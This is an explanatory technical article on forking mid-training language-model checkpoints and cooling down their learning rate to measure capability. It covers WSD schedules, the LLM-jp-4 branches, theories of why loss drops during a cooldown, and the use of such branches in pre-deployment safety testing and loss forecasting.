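# Short Learning-Rate Cooldowns of Mid-Training Checkpoints as Tests of Capability

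## Forking a training run and cooling down the copy

A cooldown branch is a short side run that developers split off from the training of a large language model to find out how capable the model already is. They copy the partly trained model, train the copy further while lowering its learning rate to zero or near it, and test the result. The original continues training as before. Developers do this because a model in the middle of training usually scores lower than it would after a cooldown.

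### Pretraining, loss and the learning rate

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers known as weights. It takes in text and puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Pretraining is the long first stage of its making. The network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training software keeps adjusting the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how far the model still falls short. For a text of $M$ tokens it is

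$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ and would here be 10.

Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes this raw model and can forecast its strength after pretraining. Loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which developers teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

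Training moves in steps. At each step the software computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower it, and moves the weights that way:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta(n)\,u_n.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the set of all the weights after $n$ steps, $u_n$ is the direction of the update, and $\eta(n)$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The direction comes from an optimizer, usually Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and one of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state and take more memory than the weights. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai et al., 2021) reports 8 GiB for the weights of an image model with two billion parameters and another 16 GiB for Adam's averages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from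 one point in training, usually stored with the optimizer state.

### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them bouncing around a good setting instead of settling into it, so training usually ends at a low rate. Training usually begins with a warmup, a short rise in the rate from zero, because the large gradients of an untrained network can destabilise the optimizer. Learning-rate schedules differ in what happens between the warmup and the low final rate.

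For years the default was the cosine schedule. After a warmup of $N_w$ steps, in a run of $N$ steps, the rate follows

$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(n-N_w)}{N-N_w}\right),$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak rate and $\eta_{\min}$ the final one, typically a tenth of the peak. The total length $N$ stands inside the cosine, so the rate at every step after warmup depends on where the developer has decided to stop. Halfway down the curve the rate is 55% of its peak. A checkpoint from that moment is partly decayed: it has lost some of the speed of a high rate and has not yet had the full benefit of a low one.

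Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, point out that at every point before the end of a cosine run, the model performs worse than it could after the same amount of training. A cosine run is also hard to extend, because by the last step the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes loss spikes from which training recovers slowly. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a 36-million-parameter model with cosine schedules of several lengths. At all four stopping points they examined, the schedule whose length matched the run gave the lowest loss. Testing a model fairly at four points in training therefore requires four separate cosine runs from scratch.

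The warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD, removes the stopping point from all but the last stretch. In the notation of Hägele and colleagues, it is

$$\eta(n)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n}{N_w}\,\eta_{\max} & n<N_w\\[2mm] \eta_{\max} & N_w\le n\le N-N_d\\[1mm] f(n)\,\eta_{\max} & n>N-N_d\end{cases}$$

with $n$ the current step, $N_w$ the number of warmup steps, $N_d$ the number of cooldown steps, $N$ the last step, and $f$ any function that falls steadily from 1 towards 0. A straight line will do. Hägele and colleagues got lower losses from a shape that drops steeply at first and then flattens out:

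$$f(n) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{n-(N-N_d)}{N_d}}.$$

During the long middle phase, the learning rate does not depend on the run's total length $N$, so the developer does not have to pick a stopping point until a cooldown begins.

The name comes from MiniCPM, a family of small models built at Tsinghua University and Modelbest, but the schedule's shape is older. Zhai and colleagues wanted to compare image models after several training durations without restarting from scratch each time. They added a linear cooldown to the end of a main phase that could continue indefinitely, and showed cooldowns after roughly 200,000, 400,000 and 500,000 steps of one run. For their own models, they chose a main phase in which the learning rate declines slowly over one in which it stays constant. Hägele and colleagues credit them with the "trapezoidal" schedule, named for its outline on a graph, though *Descending through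 a Crowded Valley* (2020), a survey of optimizers, lists a "long trapezoid" from 2018.

WSD has since spread to very large runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the new standard for large-scale pretraining, while *ScheduleFree+* (2026) says only that some frontier runs have used schedules like it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes one such run, which kept the learning rate constant for about 20 trillion tokens and then lowered it to a hundredth of that value over about 5 trillion more.

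The effect of this flexibility on model quality is less settled. Hägele and colleagues found almost no loss. Their one-billion-parameter model, after 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.26 on a set of common benchmarks with cosine and 46.23 with a constant rate and a square-root cooldown. But in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), a tuned cosine schedule beat WSD at both durations tested on a 125-million-parameter model. *ScheduleFree+* reports that a plain linear decay, tuned to the same run length, consistently did better than WSD. Zhai and colleagues also preferred linear decay when the duration is known and final. *Anytime Training* gives a reason to expect some loss. The best peak rate depends on the length of the run, so no single main run has the ideal rate for every possible stopping point. A cooled-down checkpoint may therefore score slightly below a model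 planned for that exact length. The evidence for this comes from small models, and this gap is separate from the large one between a constant-rate checkpoint and a finished model.

### Making one branch

Suppose a run has reached step $n_0$ in its constant phase and its developers want to know how capable the model is. They save a checkpoint or use one they saved earlier, since a cooldown can start from an old checkpoint just as well. The copy needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. With the weights alone, Adam's averages would restart from zero, and developers would normally add a new warmup to get through the first unreliable steps, which disturbs the model they meant to measure. In the experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), training that continued without resetting the optimizer or warming up again used new data more efficiently than ordinary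 fine-tuning, probably because it avoided this disruption. The paper asks developers to publish both the weights and the optimizer state from before the cooldown.

The developers then choose the cooldown's length $N_d$, its shape $f$ and its data. The branch ends at step $n_0+N_d$, and too short a cooldown yields only part of the improvement. The data can be the main run's mixture or one richer in, for example, mathematics and code. With the same mixture, only the learning rate differs between the branch and the main run over those steps, so it is the obvious cause of any difference in score.

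The developers then resume training on the copy, lowering the learning rate according to $f$. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, the branches used the same batch size, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), optimizer averaging constants and context length as the constant phase, with no new warmup. When the rate reaches its floor, the developers run their benchmarks on the copy.

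The cooldown doesn't change the main run's weights, and the main run continues from step $n_0$ at the full learning rate, either on the same machines after the cooldown or on other machines at the same time. Hu and colleagues checked that continuing this way does no harm. They cooled a small model down, returned to the checkpoint from before the cooldown, trained it further at the high rate and cooled it down again. The second cooldown also brought the loss to the level of a cosine run planned for the longer duration.

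### The three branches of LLM-jp-4

A recent Japanese project used this procedure in a training run of trillions of tokens. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail two models trained from scratch. One is a dense model, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token, and has 8.6 billion parameters. Its first phase of pretraining ran to about 6.3 trillion tokens, with each step processing 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The learning rate rose to $3\times10^{-4}$ over 2,000 steps and stayed there.

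Before committing to WSD, they compared it with cosine on a smaller-scale proxy run. At 100,000 steps, a WSD run with a 20,000-step cooldown already had a lower loss than cosine. At 500,000 steps, about 2 trillion tokens, WSD with a long cooldown had a lower loss and scored higher on Japanese and English benchmarks. This result conflicts with the small-model comparisons in *Anytime Training*, and it comes from a run much closer in length to those this report is about.

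In the first phase, Liu and colleagues forked the dense model three times. Each cooldown lasted 100,000 steps, about 210 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero following the square-root shape. The rate therefore fell to half its peak in the first 25,000 steps and to zero over the remaining 75,000. The starting points in the table can be calculated from the step counts and the batch size.

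| Branch | Cooldown starts | Cooldown ends | Cooldown as share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| decay1m | step 900,000 (1.9T tokens) | step 1,000,000 (2.1T tokens) | 10% |
| decay2m | step 1,900,000 (4.0T tokens) | step 2,000,000 (4.2T tokens) | 5% |
| decay3m | step 2,900,000 (6.1T tokens) | step 3,000,000 (6.3T tokens) | 3.3% |

Liu and colleagues tracked training with two benchmark suites, llm-jp-eval and the Swallow evaluation, which together cover Japanese and English tasks. Scores climbed steadily on the main run and rose rapidly on every branch soon after the learning rate began to fall. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a final assessment, but the scores are well suited to showing the effect of a cooldown. The first two branches can each be compared with the main run at the token count where the branch ended, because the main run passed through that count at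 the full rate. The jump also appeared three times, at points 2 trillion tokens apart, so a lucky checkpoint is unlikely to explain it.

The LLM-jp-4 team branched its training run because the final token budget might change during a long programme and because it wanted to compare checkpoints at several budgets. With cosine schedules, models trained to 2.1 trillion and 4.2 trillion tokens would have had different learning rates almost from the start. The branches instead share one warmup and one constant-rate path, and each then gets a cooldown of the same length and shape, so decay2m differs from decay1m mostly in having 2.1 trillion more tokens of training.

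A branch can also be kept as the main model. The team chose decay3m as the final checkpoint of the first phase, then trained on about 4.2 trillion more tokens from a mixture with more mathematics and code. Partway through this second phase, between steps 200,000 and 250,000, they cooled down another copy and used it as the common starting point for trials of later training data. When the learning rate began to fall near the end of the phase, after roughly 10 trillion tokens in all, scores again rose sharply, most of all on a set of hard reasoning tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

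### Readings for safety during a run

LLM-jp's developers wanted to know how good their model was getting. A developer who fears that a model is becoming dangerous needs the same information before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, calls for tests of the full extent of a model's capabilities both during development and before deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, finds that developers' policies typically call for tests at both of those times and again after deployment.

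A constant-rate checkpoint is a poor guide to a model's capability because its scores are low and unsteady. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that benchmark results in the constant phase vary widely from one checkpoint to the next, and that the conventional remedy is a dedicated cooldown run. Suppose a developer has set a limit of 60% on a test of hacking skill, and the raw checkpoint scores 52% but would score 61% after a cooldown. The raw score does not show that the developer, or anyone who stole the checkpoint, could bring the model over the limit with a few per cent of extra training.

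The question became more urgent in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It was also worried about the risks of developing and testing such a model internally. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a run starts from a pretrained model, so developers can branch during pretraining to get a first measurement of that model while there is still time to prepare.

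*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers pull checkpoints for safety testing throughout training. A compulsory waiting period before internal use would cover a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint, pretrained or later, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If developers tested only constant-learning-rate checkpoints during pretraining, the waiting period could take effect later than if they cooled down copies before testing.

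## Why scores jump when the learning rate falls

During a cooldown the weights change less and less, yet the loss falls much faster than it did while the learning rate was constant. Hu and colleagues measured both in the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model. In every layer, the largest change in any single weight from one checkpoint to the next rose and fell with the learning rate. The usual explanation is that training at a high rate makes progress that is not yet visible in the loss.

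### A river between steep walls

Most later work builds on *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024). A loss landscape has a point for every setting of the model's weights, and the height at each point is the loss. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the landscape of pretraining resembles a deep valley with steep walls and a river along its floor. The river slopes gently downhill, and a model that follows it for a long way reaches a much lower loss. Each training step uses a random batch of text, so part of its direction is noise, and at a high learning rate this noise keeps pushing the weights up one wall or the other.

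If the loss landscape is pictured as a river valley, the loss is the height of the river at the point the weights have reached, plus the height of the weights above the river. A high learning rate moves the weights along the river faster but keeps them high on the valley walls. When the rate falls, the weights settle towards the floor and their height above the river mostly disappears. A model trained at a low rate from the start would stay near the floor and have a lower loss for a while, but it would have travelled much less far downstream.

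In the theorems, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. The weights' progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, and their height above it is proportional to the current learning rate. Cooldown steps add to the sum too, so the weights keep moving downstream, but more slowly, while they settle.

### The noisy quadratic

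A single weight on a curved loss is enough to derive both effects. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best setting and $\lambda$ is the curvature, which is large for a steep wall and small for a flat river. At each step the optimizer uses the true gradient $\lambda x$ plus a random error $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \eta(\lambda x_n + \xi_n) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_n - \eta\,\xi_n.$$

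The average distance from the minimum shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The variance $V$ of $x$ shrinks too, but every step adds fresh noise:

$$V_{n+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,V_n + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ lies between 0 and 2, the two effects eventually balance. Setting $V_{n+1}=V_n$ gives $V=\eta\sigma^2/\big(\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)\big)$, and the average loss above the minimum is half of $\lambda V$:

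$$E = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}\quad\text{for small }\eta\lambda.$$

In a steep direction with $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, for example, the excess loss at a learning rate of 0.1 is about 0.026, and further training at that rate will not lower it. Cutting the rate to 0.01 lowers the excess loss to about 0.0025. This happens quickly, with only 1% of the difference remaining 230 steps after the cut.

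In a flat direction with $\lambda=0.001$, 37% of the original distance is left after 10,000 steps at the high rate, compared with 90% at the low rate. During the 230 steps after the cut, the weight covers about 0.2% of its remaining distance, compared with 2.3% if the rate had stayed high. A long stretch at a high rate followed by a short one at a low rate therefore gets most of the benefit of both.

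The approximate excess, $\eta\sigma^2/4$, does not depend on curvature. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derive the same expression and conclude that a cooldown should remove roughly the same amount of loss wherever in the constant phase it starts. That would be convenient for anyone comparing branches, but it assumes that $\sigma^2$ stays put. *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out that gradient variance grows over the course of training, and argues that a low final rate matters more the more tokens a model has processed. So a developer can't safely measure the gap once, early on, and add it to every later raw score. (Wen and colleagues' theorem puts the excess per steep direction at $\eta\sigma^2/2$, twice the figure here. Both are linear in $\eta$.)

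### How well real models fit

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws* tests the linear relation on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Each run held the learning rate at $6\times10^{-4}$, then lowered it over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps to a different floor, $\eta_{\min}$. For the higher floors, the final loss followed a straight line, $3.145+110\,\eta_{\min}$. At very low floors, the loss no longer followed this line, and it was lowest with a floor of about $5\times10^{-5}$ instead of zero. The paper attributes this to the rate falling too fast for the bouncing to die down.

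Qiu, Xiao and colleagues predicted whole loss curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). Their transformers had 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of small synthetic images. They started from the loss of a constant-rate run and corrected it by the product of a coefficient, the change in learning rate and the measured gradient noise. A quadratic model of the loss implies a coefficient of 0.25, and a fitted value of 0.21 reproduced the curves across several schedules, model sizes and run lengths. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) uses the same relation and only the constant-rate run to forecast the loss after the learning rate is lowered to zero, and reports good agreement. These results are the best quantitative support for the noise explanation, though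 they concern loss and not benchmark scores.

If noise is the problem, larger batches should reduce the need for cooldowns, because gradient variance is inversely proportional to batch size. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tested a very large batch of 4,096 sequences. At that size, a constant learning rate with weight averaging generally beat cosine decay at every training length beyond the standard compute-optimal one. This result is consistent with the prediction, but averaging also reduces noise, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of batch size.

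Hu and colleagues examined the gradients directly in a model of 0.2 billion parameters. After the cooldown began at step 8,000, the gradients of successive steps mostly pointed in similar directions and became smaller, as one would expect if the weights were settling. The estimated curvature along the path also rose by about a factor of ten, which the simple quadratic cannot reproduce because its $\lambda$ is constant. Part of the rise comes from the formula they used, which divides by a quantity that shrinks as the slope does. But Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, estimated the largest curvature in any direction and found that it also tends to rise during cooldown.

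Scores may jump because a lower learning rate lets the weights settle in narrower parts of the loss landscape. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ is stable at learning rate $\eta$ only if $\eta\lambda<2$, so the weights cannot remain where the curvature exceeds 20 at a rate of 0.1, or 200 at a rate of 0.01. As well as removing noise, the cooldown may therefore move the copy's weights to a region where the main run could not have stayed at its higher rate.

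### Straight lines through the landscape

Another test, which needs no gradients, blends the weights $\theta_A$ before a cooldown with the weights $\theta_B$ after it and measures the loss of $(1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Hägele and colleagues ran this test in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* and found that the loss dropped smoothly over the whole range. If the cooldown had moved the model across a region of high loss to an unrelated solution, the blends in between would probably have been worse than either end. They concluded that the model moves within one connected basin.

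Wen and colleagues ran the matching test for the constant phase. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate and interpolated between the weights of its checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. This time the loss was lower between the checkpoints than at either one, as expected if they sit at different places on the valley walls. In the quadratic, averaging two independent positions halves the variance, which reduces the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.013. When they instead branched at 20 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion, the loss fell steadily along the line from the branch point to the final checkpoint.

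Belloni and colleagues reproduced both shapes in a language model with 160 million parameters and in an image classifier with 334,000. Wen and colleagues attribute the valley shape to language. They argue that tokens with one predictable continuation form the flat river, and tokens with many plausible continuations form the steep walls. An image classifier doesn't predict a next token, so the valley shape must have a more general cause, even if the uncertainty of language contributes.

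*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss of a 210-million-parameter model in two directions at once, one towards the final weights and one along the next ten optimizer steps. The plots show a clear valley at the start of the cooldown, a fainter one halfway through, and only a basin at the end.

These plots show one- or two-dimensional slices of a space with more than a hundred million dimensions, and a slice can look like a valley even if the whole landscape isn't one. The theorems assume a single river direction, and once they include noise, they also assume that the river is straight and that no noise acts along it. They cover plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step follows the gradient of the batch, but not Adam. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley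 Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the analysis to momentum, one of Adam's components. Wen and colleagues call the river valley a metaphor, and a real network may not divide neatly into flat and steep directions. Along a direction of intermediate curvature, the weights would partly settle and partly keep moving during a cooldown.

### The drop in convex theory

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, derive the same drop without assuming a valley. Their theory covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped in the sense that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The bowl can have a kink at the bottom, as $|x|$ does, where the slope stays at 1 or −1 however close $x$ is to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight at 0.03 jumps to −0.07 and back indefinitely. With a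 learning rate of 0.01, it gets to within 0.01 of the minimum. The lower rate helps because the gradients do not shrink near the minimum, which can be due to a kink, as in this noise-free example, or to noise.

Their result limits how far the expected loss can be from its minimum after $T$ steps. With $D$ for the starting distance and $G$ for the largest typical gradient, the limit at a constant rate is

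$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}},\qquad H_{T-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}\approx\ln T.$$

A cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes the logarithm from the bound. For 100,000 steps, with the best learning rate for each schedule, the factor in front of $DG/\sqrt T$ is about 3.6 for a constant rate and 2.7 for a linear cooldown over the last fifth of the run. The bound drops sharply when the cooldown starts, and its curve over training closely resembles the measured loss of a language model with 210 million parameters.

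A limit of this kind is an upper bound, so the true loss could lie far below it. Schaipp and colleagues therefore computed lower bounds on the worst-case loss, which showed the same sharp drop. They also saw the drop when they minimised a simple convex function of two variables. The theory also predicts that a linear decay over the whole run needs about twice the peak learning rate of a schedule with a 20% cooldown, and a sweep on a model with 124 million parameters matched this almost exactly.

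The theorem does not strictly apply to the language models, because their loss is not convex and they were trained with AdamW rather than SGD. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the theory still matches the training results. Belloni and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that at nearly every point they sampled, a step against the gradient led closer to the final weights, and AdamW's updates pointed in broadly the same direction as such a step. Training therefore seems to follow a path on which the loss behaves almost as if it were convex.

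The convex theory and the river valley are compatible, since the simplest river valley in Wen and colleagues' paper is a convex function. But if an ordinary kinked bowl also produces the drop, a sudden fall in loss is not evidence for a valley in particular. That evidence has to come from the blended checkpoints and curvature measurements.

### Revealing and teaching

Wen and colleagues describe the cooldown as revealing progress that the high rate had hidden. This can't be the whole of it, because a cooldown is also further training on new tokens. Suppose a copy leaves the main run at step $n_0$ and its cooldown lasts $N_d$ steps. Writing $S$ for a benchmark score, its improvement splits into two parts:

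$$S_{\text{branch}}(n_0+N_d)-S_{\text{main}}(n_0)=\underbrace{S_{\text{branch}}(n_0+N_d)-S_{\text{main}}(n_0+N_d)}_{\text{cooldown gain}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{main}}(n_0+N_d)-S_{\text{main}}(n_0)}_{\text{ordinary training}}.$$

To separate the effect of the lower learning rate from the effect of the additional training, developers need a token-matched control, which is a copy of the checkpoint trained on the same tokens in the same order at a constant learning rate. If the branch uses the main run's data, the main run is the control. If the branch switches to selected data, which can teach new skills, the control has to use that data too.

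The cooldown gain reflects differences in progress along the river as well as what the cooldown reveals. The learning rates in a square-root cooldown add up to a third of what they would at the constant rate. If progress along the river follows that sum, each 210-billion-token cooldown in LLM-jp-4 moved the model only as far as 70 billion tokens at the full rate would have. The control would then be 140 billion tokens further along, and the branch would beat it only if settling helped more than that extra progress. Comparing the branch with the main run at step $n_0+N_d/3$ would put both models at about the same point on the river, so they would differ mostly in noise. Qiu and colleagues compare loss curves in this way, at equal summed rates. The token-matched control is still safer because it does not depend on the theory.

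Some of the progress made during a cooldown lasts. Wen and colleagues raised the rate again and continued training from the cooled-down model, instead of returning to the checkpoint from before the cooldown. This did slightly better for the same total compute, in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens. If the cooldown had only removed noise, the high rate would have brought the noise back and neither method would have had an advantage. Dremov and colleagues found traces of the cooldown text in the weights. Their cooled-down models fitted batches from partway through the cooldown especially well, and the last batches less so, because the rate was almost zero by then.

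Wen and colleagues also ran a small token-matched comparison. They invented cities whose residents' names were either nearly all the same or widely varied, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences giving a resident's name, once at a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The falling rate gave lower loss overall and helped most where the names were most varied (a rank correlation of 0.39). For cities with one dominant name, the constant rate did slightly better. In this experiment, the cooldown improved the model's probability estimates but not its predictions of near-certain facts.

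Scores on benchmarks with a single right answer may jump during a cooldown because many answers take a long chain of tokens. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it completes the chain 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the chain 61% of the time. A small reduction in noise could therefore raise scores a lot on multi-step problems and very little on questions that need one recalled fact. Nobody has tested this explanation against the available cooldown branches. In the one-billion-parameter run of Hägele and colleagues, some benchmarks rose when the cooldown started and others did not. Dremov and colleagues looked for changes in the model's internal features during cooldown but reached no useful conclusion.

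## What a cooldown branch measures and what it leaves out

Researchers can make several different models from a checkpoint before testing it, so there are at least five answers to how good the checkpoint is.

| Score | Model that takes the test | How developers can find the score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The checkpoint as saved, at the constant learning rate | Test it directly |
| Finish-now score | The base model that would result from properly ending pretraining here, under a stated recipe | Cool down a branch and test it |
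| End-of-run score | The base model at the end of the planned pretraining run | Forecast it, or wait |
| Score after post-training | The checkpoint after fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning | Post-train a copy and test it |
| Best score under full elicitation | The checkpoint with the best prompts, tools and extra training that a stated budget allows | Search for it, which yields only a minimum |

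Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. It needs a stated budget because unlimited extra training would allow finishing the whole run, and the score would no longer measure the original checkpoint. Even within a budget, nobody can prove they have found the best prompts and tools.

A cooldown branch estimates only the finish-now score, and only for the recipe the developers used, including the cooldown's length, shape, final learning rate and data. In a small-scale trial for the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, longer cooldowns kept improving performance over the whole range tested, and length mattered far more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or slightly above it. Two teams using different recipes could therefore get different but equally valid scores from the same checkpoint.

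The score after post-training can be very far from the finish-now score. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real bugs in software projects. Five solved nothing, including the base models of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron Ultra families, which scored 80.6% and 70.7% after post-training. The sixth, a Qwen model, scored 20.2%, but its family ranked only fourth of the six after post-training. A branch's score of 0% on a test like this is therefore almost useless for predicting what the same model could do as a trained agent.

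Signals from a base model partly predict what post-training will improve, but gains from an earlier post-training run predict it better. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the two problem by problem. The gains of one post-trained version predicted those of another version of the same base model with a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for a second. This was better than the best signal from the base model alone. Each comparison used versions of the same finished base model, so it is unclear how well gains measured on one branch would carry over to a later branch of the same run.

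### A skill that appears later in the run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 10 trillion tokens and wants to know whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A branch at 6 trillion tokens solves none of 100 test problems, and a branch at 8 trillion solves 30.

The measurement at 6 trillion was accurate. If the developer had ended pretraining there, the base model would have lacked the skill. But a forecast of zero for the end of the run would have been wrong by at least 30 points. More test problems or a better-shaped cooldown would not have helped, because the skill depended on training that had not happened yet.

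The branch at 8 trillion tokens is still useful because it may reveal the skill before the main run's raw checkpoints do, but it can only reveal skills that the training so far can already support. With branches 2 trillion tokens apart, the skill could also be present for almost 2 trillion tokens of training before anyone finds it, plus the time it takes to cool down and test the copy.

### From a series of branches to a forecast

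To forecast the final score from these estimates, developers must assume how scores will change with more training. They can cool down several checkpoints with the same recipe, plot the resulting scores against the number of training tokens, fit a curve and extend it to the planned end of the run. The forecast applies only if the final cooldown follows the same recipe. If developers end the run with a longer cooldown or better data, the model will probably score higher than forecast.

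Hu and colleagues used cooled-down checkpoints to fit scaling laws for MiniCPM in 2024. They first cooled down a model with 36 million parameters after different amounts of training. A power law, $L(C)=\beta C^{-\alpha}+L_0$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, fitted the resulting losses better than an exponential. They then did the same with six model sizes, cooling down six checkpoints of each, and fitted a power law in both model size and amount of data. This gave them 36 finished models from six main runs, where cosine schedules would have needed 36 separate runs. Their fit put the best ratio of data to parameters far higher than the Chinchilla law, a widely used 2022 formula for dividing computation between model size and data.

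The MiniCPM fit used only the loss at the end of each cooldown. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted a formula to every point on the loss curve, which lets developers predict the result of a schedule they have not run. The loss at step $s$ is

$$L(s)=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2,$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i,\qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{\,i-k}.$$

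Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, and $L_0$, $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants to fit. $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, which in the river picture represents distance travelled downstream. $S_2$ measures how much the learning rate has fallen and how long the model has had to benefit from the drop. When the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero and the formula becomes an ordinary power law.

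The formula includes the factor $\lambda$ because loss responds to the learning rate with a delay. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for another 300 to 1,100 steps. A cut of size $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to $S_2$ at once, $\lambda\delta$ at the next step, and so on towards a total of $\delta/(1-\lambda)$. With their value of $\lambda=0.999$, about 90% of that total arrives within 2,300 steps.

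They fitted the formula to two runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, each 20,000 steps long:

$$L = 2.628+0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}-0.411\,S_2.$$

The formula then predicted the loss curves of five schedules of 50,000 to 60,000 steps, with mean errors between 0.15% and 0.32%. For WSD, which the fit had not included, the error was 0.235%.

These numbers are enough to calculate a branch's predicted loss by hand. If a copy leaves the main run at step 54,000 and its learning rate then falls linearly from the peak of $2\times10^{-4}$ to zero at step 60,000, then $S_1=11.4$ and $S_2\approx0.167$, and the predicted loss is 2.672. The main run at step 60,000 has $S_1=12$, $S_2=0$ and a predicted loss of 2.737. By the same formula, the main run would need more than 300,000 steps to reach the branch's loss without a cooldown. That is a long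 extrapolation from short runs, but it gives a sense of how much higher a checkpoint's loss can be without a cooldown.

In this example, an error of 0.235% is about 0.006 in loss, a tenth of the 0.065 gap between the branch and the main run. That is accurate enough to be useful, although this is an average over the whole curve, and the error could be larger at the end of the cooldown. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 2% for a related formula across several model sizes, but an error close to 2% would be about as large as the gap.

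A developer can't fit the whole formula to a main run that has only used a constant learning rate, because $S_2$ has been zero throughout and any value of $C$ fits equally well. A single branch can provide the data needed to estimate $C$, and the developer can then predict the loss of later branches and of the finished run.

### Later laws and their errors

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, kept the summed learning rate and replaced $S_2$. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, the benefit of a sudden cut in the rate approaches its limit exponentially. Luo and colleagues measured a slower approach that looked more like a power law, and wrote

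$$L(t)=L_0+A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)+1\right)^{-\beta}\right].$$

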